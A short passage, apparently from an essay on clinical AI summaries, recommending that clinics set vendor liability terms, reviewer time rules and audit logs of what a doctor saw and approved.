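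A clinic can act on this without waiting for Parliament or the courts. Its contract can require the vendor to cover claims arising from faults a reviewer couldn't reasonably have detected. Its policy can state how much time reviewers get and what they must open before signing. The software should also record what was on the reviewer's screen and which version they approved. Without that record, it may be impossible a year later to tell a doctor who corrected the summary from one who never looked at it.
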